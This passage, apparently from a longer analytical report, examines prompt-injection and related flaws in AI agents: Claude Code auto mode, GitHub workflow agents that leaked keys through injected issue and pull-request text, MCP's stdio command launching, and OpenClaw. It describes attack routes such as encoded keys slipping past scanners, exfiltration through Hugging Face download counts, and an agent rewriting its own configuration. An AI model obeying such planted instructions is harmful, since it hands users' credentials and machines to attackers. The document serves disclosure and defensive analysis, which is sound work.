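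Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to judge the risks. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it had let through and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results.

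Less than three weeks later, Rehberger, who had studied ChatGPT's link checks, reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack, which gets Claude Code to run code from a downloaded archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later added a correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed hidden instructions. The attack therefore does not contradict the 0 out of 720 result, but it still puts users at risk.

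Anthropic bases its case for auto mode on how people behave. A quarter of sessions had neither prompts nor a classifier, and most other users were approving nearly everything. A careful reviewer or a well-configured sandbox may be safer than auto mode, but a default that needs no configuration protects people who would never set up a sandbox.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Anthropic's engineers write that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases, and they recommend limiting what the agent can reach before trying to steer how it behaves. They describe auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. The two sides still disagree about the default. For Claude Code, Willison has the better argument about attackers, since blocking a connection stops data from being stolen through it even if the attack gets past the model, but Anthropic has the better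 argument about accidents inside the project, which a sandbox does little to prevent. Developers can use both if they do the work of configuring the sandbox.

A browser agent is harder to contain because its purpose is to act on sites where the user is signed in. The nearest equivalent to a sandbox is a short list of permitted sites, which administrators can set, or a separate browser profile with no sensitive accounts. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends both and says the risk "is not zero". It also strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that contain sensitive company data, and tells users that they remain responsible for what Claude does. But the launch announcement promotes the product for internal dashboards and vendor portals, which often contain such data. A customer who followed the safety advice would have to give up some of the uses Anthropic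 advertises.

### Flaws that the tests leave out

The browser tests measure how often text on a page or in an email leads Claude to do harm. They do not cover commands that arrive through a channel meant for the user, such as the forged clicks and ClaudeBleed. The classifier might not help much against such commands, because it compares Claude's actions with what the user asked for, and a forged request would look like the user's own.

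The same applies when an attacker persuades the user to enter the instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would reliably have stopped this.

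Other flaws take effect before any model is involved. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code from a downloaded project before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. It fixed all three by not applying the project's settings until the user agrees. This was an ordinary software error that could be fixed completely, and no injection test would have found it.

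Malicious software packages are harder to deal with. By default, auto mode lets Claude install packages that a project already lists as requirements, since developers do this often. Willison pointed out that if the project does not specify exact versions, Claude may install a version that an attacker has just tampered with. An attacker had tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used package, the morning he wrote this. The user asked for the installation and the command is routine, so there is nothing to make the classifier block it.

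## Coding agents on GitHub: fixes without public notice

Developers also run coding agents in automated jobs on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, often with nobody watching. Starting in October 2025, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub that a stranger could make such an agent leak its access keys. All three paid him a bounty, but when he published his findings in April 2026, none had issued a CVE or an advisory, a public notice that describes a flaw and the versions it affects.

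### How a stranger's text gets near the keys

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository, where a project keeps its code, to report a bug or ask for a feature. They can also open a pull request to propose a change to the code. The repository's owners can have GitHub start an automated job, called a workflow, whenever an issue or pull request arrives. The workflow runs on a temporary computer and receives the credentials it needs, which may include a token for changing the repository, the API key used to access and pay for the AI model, and passwords for cloud services.

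As Microsoft (2026) explains, workflows used to follow steps that a developer had set in advance, such as running tests. An agent in a workflow reads the issue and decides what to do about it, and it runs on the same machine that holds the keys. In the earlier email example, the attack could not begin until the user asked for a summary, but on GitHub, opening an issue is often enough to start the agent. The damage can also spread much further than one mailbox, because an attacker who can change a popular project's code can reach everyone who installs it.

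Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. The security firm Aikido also found the risky pattern in real workflows.

### Guan's three reports

In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied each pull request's title into Claude's prompt and gave Claude unrestricted use of its tools and access to all the workflow's keys. Instructions in a title could therefore make Claude find the keys and post them in its review, where anyone could read them.

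Guan reported the flaw in October 2025. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. It also blocked the command Guan had used to find the keys, but Guan points out that another common command gives the same result. The change to the documentation was more useful. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the documentation now advises people to use the tool only on pull requests they trust, and recommends a GitHub setting that makes outsiders' workflows wait for a maintainer's approval. Following this advice would prevent the attack, but it would also stop the tool from automatically checking strangers' code, which most needs checking.

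Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own API key in a comment after reading text disguised as a trusted part of its instructions. Guan and Lyons both report that Google paid $1,337, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls the amount undisclosed. Neither Guan nor Lyons describes any change Google made in response.

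GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code for issues that people assign to it, had stronger protection. GitHub removed keys from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a key, and blocked connections to most websites. Guan got past all three defences. The keys were still in another program on the same machine, the scanner did not recognise them in encoded form, and Guan could get them out through an ordinary code change, which GitHub has to allow. Someone had to assign the issue to Copilot, but GitHub does not display the part of the issue that contained the malicious instructions.

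GitHub first closed this report, saying that the issue was known and posed no significant risk, and that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had meant to prevent this attack. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict access further.

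### What silence does to people on old versions

Many developers pin the tools in their workflows to one exact version. This keeps a workflow from running a later version that an attacker has tampered with, but it also keeps out fixes until someone has a reason to change the version number. Guan told Lyons he was certain that some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, he said, "those users may never know they are vulnerable".

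A vulnerability scanner can't warn them. It only compares the versions a company uses with databases of known flaws, so it reports nothing about a flaw that has no entry. Once an entry appears, it can take effect quickly. Red Hat's *Bug 2491853 (CVE-2026-54316)* (2026) is a ticket that the software company's tracker opened automatically 55 minutes after a later CVE for Claude Code was published. Some databases don't require a CVE. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a scanner's database, lists a Gemini flaw under its advisory number.

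The sample workflow in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* follows the latest version, so anyone who copied it automatically received the update that blocked the command. Attackers could get around that block, so these users still needed a warning not to run the tool on strangers' code. A new paragraph in the documentation reaches new customers, but few people reread the instructions for a tool that already works.

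Copilot's users didn't have to install an update, because the agent runs on GitHub's own infrastructure. But they needed to know to check old issues for hidden instructions and replace any keys that might have leaked.

### The argument that users configured it badly

None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, so the only evidence of their reasons is what they told Guan and wrote in their documentation. Anthropic said its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". A CVE usually lists which version to install, and Anthropic had no version that would make the tool safe with strangers' code. The Next Web adds that the industry has no established way to disclose flaws of this kind. These reasons explain why a CVE is an awkward fit, but not why a vendor would publish no warning at all. Microsoft had already issued a CVE for the prompt injection in Copilot Studio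 that January.

The vendors' best argument is that the danger depends on how the owner sets up the workflow. Outsiders usually send pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the project, and by default GitHub withholds keys from workflows that these pull requests trigger. An outsider could steal keys through Claude Code Security Review only if the owner had set up the workflow to receive them. However, the default does not cover workflows triggered by issues, and Guan had attacked Gemini through an issue.

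Vendors also influence the settings that owners choose. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) studied Claude Code GitHub Actions, a more general Anthropic tool for running Claude in workflows. Anthropic warned in its documentation that letting people without write access start the agent was a "significant security risk". But the company's example workflow for sorting issues allowed this, and many projects copied it. Anthropic had used the same setting in its own repository.

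RyotaK reported this on 17 January 2026. A month later, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes another coding agent. A public warning from Anthropic might not have prevented that attack, but it would have given other projects a reason to check their settings.

### Repeated repairs to Claude's GitHub tool

RyotaK had also found an ordinary coding error in the tool. The tool was supposed to act only for people who could already change the repository, but it accepted requests from any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. Anthropic ran the tool in the repository that held the tool's own code, so an attacker could have altered that code and reached every project that used it. Anthropic fixed the error in four days by requiring a human account.

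Anthropic took from February to April to fix the problem with strangers' issues, as RyotaK kept finding ways around the repairs. It stopped publishing a summary of each run by default, because the summary could contain a key. It restricted what Claude could pass to a GitHub command, and made the tool ignore issues edited after the workflow began. It also removed keys from the environment of any program Claude started.

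Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 and paid $4,800 in total, 48 times what it had paid Guan for a flaw it rated 9.4. It may have paid more because the tool RyotaK examined was meant to keep strangers out, whereas Anthropic had never promised that the security reviewer would resist injections.

Microsoft found a gap in the last of those repairs. Claude's tool for reading files ran inside the main program, which still had the keys, so an attacker could use an injection to make Claude read them. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the tool from opening some sensitive system files. The fix was fast but left the keys on the machine. RyotaK, who had by then reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, recommends that projects never let strangers start the agent, even with limited permissions.

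### The vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default settings. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors could not blame the results on users' configuration.

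Meged found three flaws in Claude's GitHub tool, each after Anthropic had repaired the one before:

- Claude Code put each command through 23 safety checks, but they treated one setting as harmless text when the computer would run it as a program. Anthropic responded by removing Claude's access to the command line.
- Meged then obtained keys through commands that only read data, which Claude Code approved automatically.
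- The last flaw let data out through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that Claude Code could fetch any page on the site without asking, even if the owner had restricted its tools.

Anyone can publish files on Hugging Face, which counts downloads. An attacker could publish several files, have Claude download some of them, and work out the stolen text from the counts. ZombieAgent's 37 links had leaked data from ChatGPT in much the same way. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude in version 2.1.163.

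OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory, describes two flaws in Gemini CLI. Owners could list the commands it was allowed to run, but in the mode that skips approval prompts, permission for one harmless command let it run any command. Gemini CLI also automatically trusted settings files in whatever folder it was working on, including a folder from a stranger's pull request. Google gave the flaws the maximum severity rating, 10.0.

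OpenAI's Codex ran in two passes that shared a folder. An attacker could use the first pass to write instructions into a file, and the second pass, which had more powers, followed them. OpenAI split the passes into isolated jobs. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that OpenAI also documented the file as untrusted. But OpenAI made the split in its own repository, so other projects with a similar setup have to make it themselves.

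### Whether disclosure had changed

Google published its advisory on 24 April, nine days after Guan's findings came out. The advisory does not cover Guan's attack, but it would have helped the users he was worried about. It lists Gemini CLI and its GitHub tool as affected, so a scanner can match either. Google also tells users who have pinned a version to upgrade and review their settings. The flaws in the advisory later received a CVE, according to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*.

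Anthropic also gave timely notice of the Hugging Face flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June, and the CVE followed on 23 June, about a month before Meged began to publish details. But the CVE covers only the last of the three flaws, and neither Witts nor Underhill mentions a CVE for the other two. The Next Web had already mentioned three CVEs in another Anthropic tool in April.

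That spring, Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw in Claude Code without announcing it. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* says that attackers could get around the sandbox's list of permitted websites from 20 October 2025 until 31 March 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it on 3 April. Guan does not dispute the dates. A spokesperson quoted in *Even Claude agrees* said that anyone can view the public code change that contained the fix.

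Users would still have to read through the code changes and recognise which one mattered. Attackers have more reason to do this work, because they can learn from a fix what is wrong with older versions. This flaw was also an ordinary coding error with a definite fix, so the difficulty of writing a CVE for prompt injection can't explain the lack of public notice. Microsoft's account of the file-reading flaw, which Anthropic fixed in May, doesn't mention a CVE either.

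The June CVE partly made up for this by accident, because anyone who upgraded to version 2.1.163 in response also received the two earlier fixes. Until then, people on older versions had gone more than ten weeks without a scanner warning about the sandbox flaw.

That warning looked more urgent to companies that used the previous scoring system than to those that used the newest. The security firm Intruder lists the Hugging Face flaw at 9.1 under the previous system and 6.0 under the newest. The higher score assumes that an attacker can also alter data, which the CVE does not describe. The lower score assumes that a user plays some part in the attack. That is reasonable on a developer's laptop, but it probably understates the danger in a workflow that starts automatically whenever a stranger opens an issue.

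Disclosure had therefore improved by August, mostly for flaws that a new version could fix. OpenAI's response suggests that vendors still address flaws in workflow design through documentation, which scanners do not check.

### Less access or more filtering

Google's new defaults limit what the agent can do. Gemini CLI runs only the commands on the owner's list, and it ignores a folder's settings until the owner marks the folder as trusted. These limits broke some existing workflows, and Google warned that others might fail without showing an error. Owners can make Gemini CLI trust folders by default again with one line, but in its advisory Google tells those who handle text from strangers to review its security guidance first.

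OpenAI's split also limits access, because instructions planted in the first job can no longer reach the more powerful one through a shared folder. Anthropic's fixes are of several kinds. Removing the command line considerably reduced what Claude can do, and requiring a human account restricts who can start it. Ignoring edited issues filters what Claude reads, while blocking particular files and turning off the public summary each close one route of attack.

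All of these changes leave the keys on the machine. GitHub, Google and Anthropic each tried to hide keys from the commands an agent runs, but researchers found the keys in the main program each time. A vendor could instead keep the model's API key on another machine, in a separate program that contacts the model for the agent. An attacker who injected an instruction could still waste the project's money but could not steal the key.

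Under Microsoft's rule for workflows, an agent that reads strangers' text and has access to secrets should not be able to change anything. This is stricter than avoiding Willison's "lethal trifecta". Even a simple agent that labels new issues breaks the rule, because it reads strangers' text, holds an API key and writes labels. A project could follow the rule more closely by having the agent only choose one of ten labels and letting ordinary code apply it. If the agent still held a key, each choice could leak about 3.3 bits of it. Leaking a 16-character secret like the one in the ChatGPT example would take 26 issues, which a maintainer would have a fair chance of noticing.

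This would suit a labelling agent, but an agent that writes code needs to do much more than choose from a list. The simplest protection for that work, described in Anthropic's documentation, is to have a maintainer look at an outsider's contribution before the agent does. Small projects with few maintainers would have to know that the setting exists, and Meged advised security teams to "read the defaults, not the documentation." The reviews would also take up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save these projects.

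## The Model Context Protocol: a reported flaw called expected behaviour

Most of the vendors whose coding agents leaked keys on GitHub changed something in their products, even if they told nobody. In January 2026 Anthropic changed only its documentation in response to a different report, from the security firm OX Security. The firm had found that attackers could run commands on other people's computers through products built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected.

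### How a configuration entry starts a program

MCP gives agents and tools a common format for messages, so a developer can write one connection to a calendar or a database and use it with many agents. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that OpenAI adopted the standard in March 2025 and that Google DeepMind followed. Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation that December.

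The program that offers a tool to the agent is called an MCP server, although it often runs on the user's own computer. The default way to connect to a local one is called stdio, short for standard input/output, and works like this:

1. A configuration entry names a program and the options to start it with.
2. The agent's software asks the operating system to start that program.
3. The two exchange messages through the text channels that the operating system gives every program, without using the network.
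4. If the program answers in MCP's format, the agent can use its tools. If not, the agent's software reports an error.

By step 4 the program has already run. An entry that names a command to delete files would therefore delete the files and then produce an error message.

### What OX Security demonstrated

OX first noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users enter the command for their own MCP server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that any system command OX entered there ran on the machine hosting the agent. OX traced the cause through a LangChain library to MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to add MCP to a product.

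OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, describes several ways for an attacker to get a command into the configuration. What the attacker needed beforehand varied a good deal:

| Target | What the attacker needed | What OX showed |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow, IBM's open-source tool for building agents | Access to its web address, since it gave anyone a session token | Full control of the machine running it |
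| Letta, an online platform for agents | An account | Commands run on the company's own servers, through a stdio option missing from the settings page |
| Flowise, another agent builder | A way to enter an MCP configuration | A way around its list of permitted commands |
| Windsurf, a coding assistant | A user who visited a malicious site and copied a prompt from it | The agent changed its own configuration file, and the new entry ran at once |
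| Online directories of MCP servers | A submission | Nine of 11 accepted a harmless test entry |

OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click" because the user did not have to approve the change, though they did have to copy the prompt. OX made more than 30 reports to various projects and ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers.

OX's list of CVEs covers ten products. When OX published it, three had patches (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), one had only a warning and six had no confirmed fix. Two of the products share a CVE number, which is probably a mistake. All the CVEs are for products built on MCP, so a scanner can flag LiteLLM but has no entry for the design the products share.

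The estimates of the flaw's reach are much weaker evidence than the demonstrations. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report, OX counted 7,374 servers on the public internet as vulnerable. VentureBeat describes them as servers with stdio active, but that alone doesn't make a server vulnerable, because an attacker also needs a way to choose the command. OX extrapolated its figure of up to 200,000 from that count.

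OX also refers to 150 million downloads. The blog post lists 73 million for the official Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for the FastMCP library, which add up to 152 million. If OX added these to get its figure, it probably counted some installations twice, since installing a project that depends on the SDK can also download the SDK. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly, so the number of people at risk could be far smaller than the download count.

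### The reply and the new documentation

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic's reply is known only through OX, because by early May the company had made no public statement and had not answered VentureBeat's questions. According to OX's report, Anthropic called launching commands "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design "a secure default". Other companies agreed. LangChain said that application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input, and the makers of FastMCP said that the standard required starting a program.

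Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic edited MCP's security policy to recommend that developers use stdio adapters "with caution". OX's researchers said the edit "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that the edit was a meaningful step but wanted firmer controls than guidance.

The documentation later became more specific. By July, the Model Context Protocol project's security page explained that neither program in a stdio connection has any protection from the other, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". By August, the protocol's *Security Best Practices* required agent software that offers one-click installation of local MCP servers to show the user the exact, complete command and get explicit approval before running it. It also recommended running the servers in a sandbox.

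These are good rules for a person installing a tool on a laptop. They would not have protected LangFlow, where the attacker was using the settings page and would have approved the command. They also don't clearly cover Windsurf, where the agent edited the file itself and nobody clicked to install anything.

### Is it a flaw to run a configured command?

The whole purpose of a stdio entry is to start a program. Software has to start a program to find out whether it supports MCP, although flyingpenguin complains that MCP runs the command before validating it. Software could first compare the program's name with a list, but that would not show whether the program supports MCP.

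Anthropic's phrase "secure default" is also accurate in one respect. The best-practice guide recommends stdio for local MCP servers because it allows only the agent's software to reach them. If a server listens on a network port instead, other programs on the computer might be able to connect to it.

Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, argues that OX found something narrower than its title suggests. The affected products all launch MCP servers, and each let someone untrusted influence what it launched. Smimite, whose own project includes an MCP server, still calls this "a realistic, high-impact integration failure pattern". That seems the fairest description, because LangFlow had a serious vulnerability that let a stranger take over the machine, but the SDK handled LangFlow's command just as it handles one that a developer writes by hand.

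### When the attacker already has control

Anthropic's best defence, as VentureBeat sets it out, is that anyone who can edit the configuration file already has the authority to run programs on the computer, so running one more gives them nothing new. By this argument, an attacker who can change the file has already broken in, and a report that starts from that point doesn't demonstrate a break-in.

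Software maintainers see many reports like this. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a maintainer's essay that does not discuss MCP, gives the example of a web framework with a function for adding headers to a page. If a developer passes a stranger's text straight into that function, an attacker might misuse it, but the essay treats this as a mistake in the developer's application. It compares the framework to a pencil, which someone could use as a weapon, and says that making pencils break on impact would not improve security.

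The essay also proposes a test for reported flaws, which is to demonstrate the whole attack under realistic conditions. OX's simplest example, in which a developer passes a user's text to the SDK as a command, would fail this test. The attacks on LangFlow and Letta pass, because OX started with no more access than a visitor or an ordinary customer. The attack on Windsurf started from a web page. The agent could write to its own configuration file, so a prompt injection was enough to give the attacker the authority that, in Anthropic's argument, belongs only to the computer's owner.

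Anthropic gave OX a second reason, that a change to the file "requires explicit user permission". This applies to coding assistants that ask before they edit. Cursor gave the same answer, and OX says Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all required some user action. But VentureBeat points out that a person who approves a change to a settings file may not realise it will start a program. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most testers approved the command even when the danger was visible.

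### Who is best placed to add the check

An application's developer knows where a command came from, but the SDK receives only text, which looks the same whether the developer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a form. This is a strong reason to put the check in the application, where a developer can require a login, remove the option to enter commands or offer a fixed menu of tools.

Flowise is the best evidence that developers cannot be relied on to do this well. Its developers knew about the risk, allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters. OX Security bypassed these protections in one step by using one of the allowed programs to run other commands. OX argues that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them should not each have to discover and solve the same problem.

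But the bypass is also evidence against one of OX's own proposals, a list of permitted commands built into the official SDKs. If the list contained only program names, and one of those programs could run others, attackers could use the same trick on every product built with those SDKs. The list has to specify the permitted options as well as the program, so somebody must know in advance which tools people will want to run.

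### One change to the standard or many patches

A change by Anthropic would have taken time to protect every product, although OX says that one change would have done so "instantly". A new SDK protects a product only after its developers adopt it and customers install the updated product, and many developers pin an exact SDK version. MCP also has ten official SDKs, though the project has a procedure for repairing several together.

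According to flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a security tool for agents, Anthropic declined all four of the changes OX proposed. Besides the list of permitted commands, these were:

- Starting only programs described in a manifest, a file prepared in advance. This would stop a stranger from typing a new command into LangFlow. It would not stop the Windsurf attack if the agent could edit the manifest.
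- Requiring developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command could vary. Since the SDK cannot tell where a command came from, it would have to demand this for every command that was not registered beforehand.
- Requiring directories to accept only entries signed by a verified developer. A signature would make a malicious developer easier to trace, but it would not show that the program was safe.

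The second change risks developers switching the mode on and forgetting about it. Letting users add their own tools is a selling point for products like Flowise, and any product that offers this needs commands that vary. VentureBeat reports the vendor's version of this objection, which is that limits in the standard would either break stdio or move the attack into whatever program stdio is still allowed to start.

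Patching products one at a time also has a weakness, because a patch to LiteLLM does not stop the next developer who connects a web form to the SDK from repeating the mistake. Rees called the same failure in so many independent projects "a distributed failure mode". Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection. Parameterised queries gave developers a safe method that was as easy to use as the unsafe one, although they did not repair old websites.

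An SDK could do the same by letting developers register complete commands at the start and having users pick one by name. OX suggested something similar. Developers who needed to allow arbitrary commands could still enable them explicitly, and scanners could then search for products that had done so. Existing products would need some work to adopt the change, and they would still have to check who is using them. Anthropic was probably right that the SDK contained no vulnerability in the usual sense, but it had an easy way to make the mistake rarer and has not publicly explained why it declined.

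OX has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it announced the findings together with new product features for detecting the problem. Its estimates of scale therefore warrant more skepticism than its demonstrations, several of which led to patches.

### Where other AI vendors draw the line

Many vendors publish rules on which reports they will accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, examined the rules of 264 AI companies. The sample came from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. It includes the largest vendors, such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but leaves out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so the results may not apply to small firms that build on other companies' models.

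The researchers could find no way to report a security flaw, not even an email address, for 96 of the vendors (36%). They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the web, and say they may have missed a few. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The figures for particular flaws rest on far fewer policies. Fourteen addressed prompt injection, and ten of those accepted reports of it (71%). Eleven addressed jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and three of those accepted reports of it (27%). The ten policies that accepted prompt injection reports make up less than 4% of the whole sample. Most of the others did not mention prompt injection, so they neither accepted nor refused reports of it.

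Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Approach to AI flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explain which reports they want or where to send them | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Take security reports but do not mention AI flaws in their own policies | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no reporting channel (96) or refuse reports about AI (7) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

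Of the 46 proactive vendors, nine actively encourage reports about AI and explain what qualifies, while 29 do little more than add AI products or flaws to a list. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.

Seven vendors exclude some reports because the reports describe expected model behaviour, and Anthropic gave OX a similar answer. Google argues that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI says that problems with a model "cannot be fixed directly". This usual reason does not apply to the part of MCP that starts programs, because that part is ordinary code. Its maintainers could change it quickly, but they object that the change would be wrong or useless.

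Vendors are much more willing to accept a report that describes the harm in ordinary security terms. All nine policies that addressed unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and all eight that addressed actions without proper authority accepted reports of those. The attack on LangFlow would fit easily under such a rule in LangFlow's own policy. The study does not settle whether the maker of a shared component should also accept a report of the attack.

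It does identify the related problem that researchers may not know whom to tell when a product relies on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that the product's vendor either forward such reports or name the model's supplier and point to its policy. OX had the same problem with MCP. LangChain and Anthropic each told OX the behaviour was expected, and LangFlow's maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge its report.

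A published policy is also a poor guide to what a vendor will repair. Anthropic is among the nine most supportive vendors in the study, but it turned down OX's proposals. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, yet Cursor had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on the user's computer. The study ended in August 2025 and could not cover private bounty programmes or internal testing, so some vendors may do more than their policies suggest.

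### What customers can reasonably be asked to do

Protection depends on both vendors and customers. LangFlow's developers chose to give a session token to anyone who asked. They had designed the tool for local use, but the owners of more than 915 copies exposed those copies to the internet. OX advises customers to keep such tools off the public internet, run them in a sandbox, install MCP servers only from verified directories and disable any product that still lacks a patch. These steps would also limit the damage from future flaws.

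The same division of responsibility has failed before. Ray, an open-source system for running AI workloads across many machines, did not require a login by default, and its creators said that security was the user's job. SC Media reports that many organisations connected it directly to the internet anyway, and that in early 2024 researchers uncovered attacks that had breached thousands of servers. Ray's creators may have been right about who was responsible, but requiring a login by default would have protected users who had not secured their own servers.

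Customers also need to know that they need to act. Salesforce could point Agentforce customers to a setting in the product they had bought. But a company that installs LangFlow may not know that it contains MCP, and has little reason to read the security policy of a component it never chose. Anthropic's advice to use stdio "with caution" was for developers, so it helps that company only if LangFlow's developers act on it or pass it on.

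## OpenClaw: whether fixes reach people who run the agent themselves

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers or rented servers. They direct it through chat apps such as Telegram, and it can read their mail, manage their calendars and run commands. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first called it Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. In under a week, the number of installations that Censys could see from the internet grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000.

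Unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, OpenClaw's developers cannot install a fix for their users. Claw Times, summarising a VentureBeat interview, reports that OpenClaw has no way to update many installations together, so each administrator has to install updates by hand. Owners also decide who can reach the agent and which accounts it may use. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found no privacy policy and no clear accountability if something went wrong. The software kept passwords and keys in readable text, and deleted ones could remain in backup files.

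### One click to take over the agent

OpenClaw users control the agent from a page in their browser. The page connects to the gateway, the program that runs the agent, and proves the user's identity with a stored token, which works like a password. Because of a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, the page accepted a new gateway address from a link and immediately sent the token to that address. According to the project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), a victim only had to click a malicious link or visit a malicious site.

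By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the user's own computer, so an outsider with a stolen token should not have been able to use it. But the user's browser runs on that computer, and the gateway did not check which website had opened a connection. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) describes how the security firm reached the gateway through the victim's browser, used the token to turn off the approval prompts and the sandbox, and ran a command.

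The project responded quickly. The firm Ethiack, which found the same flaw with an AI agent, reported it on the evening of 26 January, and the developers had repaired the code about 51 hours later (Branquinho, 2026, *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*). Version 2026.1.29, released in late January, contained the fix. By 2 February, GitHub's database included an advisory that listed the affected versions, described the attack and warned that local-only installations were vulnerable too. Microsoft's customers waited 90 days after the patch for comparable detail about ShareLeak.

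The new version asks users to confirm a changed gateway address, which takes little effort. Updating does not undo an earlier theft, so depthfirst also told users to replace any token that might have leaked. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation at the time.

The fix stopped the token from leaking, but the gateway still trusted local connections. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*, an independent guide to OpenClaw's security from February, called that trust a design choice. Later that month, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) showed that a web page open in the victim's browser could connect to the gateway and guess the password hundreds of times a second, because the limit on wrong guesses did not apply to local connections. After a correct guess, the gateway accepted the attacker's device without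 asking the user. A long random token would have withstood the guessing, but many people choose weaker passwords. The project fixed the flaw within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

Anyone who had updated in January therefore had to update again four weeks later, and many more flaws followed. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 published advisories between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day. OpenClaw's developers have been much more open than the vendors that fixed their GitHub agents without public notice. But few people can follow six advisories a day, so the notices mainly help those who use a scanner.

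Automatic updates would bring fixes to more people, but they would also spread a backdoor faster. OX warned that a single malicious code change or hijacked developer account could put a backdoor on hundreds of thousands of machines.

### How many installations stayed on old versions?

The best-known evidence is a scan by the firm SecurityScorecard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the scan found 40,214 OpenClaw installations at 28,663 internet addresses. This kind of scan sends requests across the internet and checks the replies for signs of OpenClaw, such as the control page's title, icon or security certificate.

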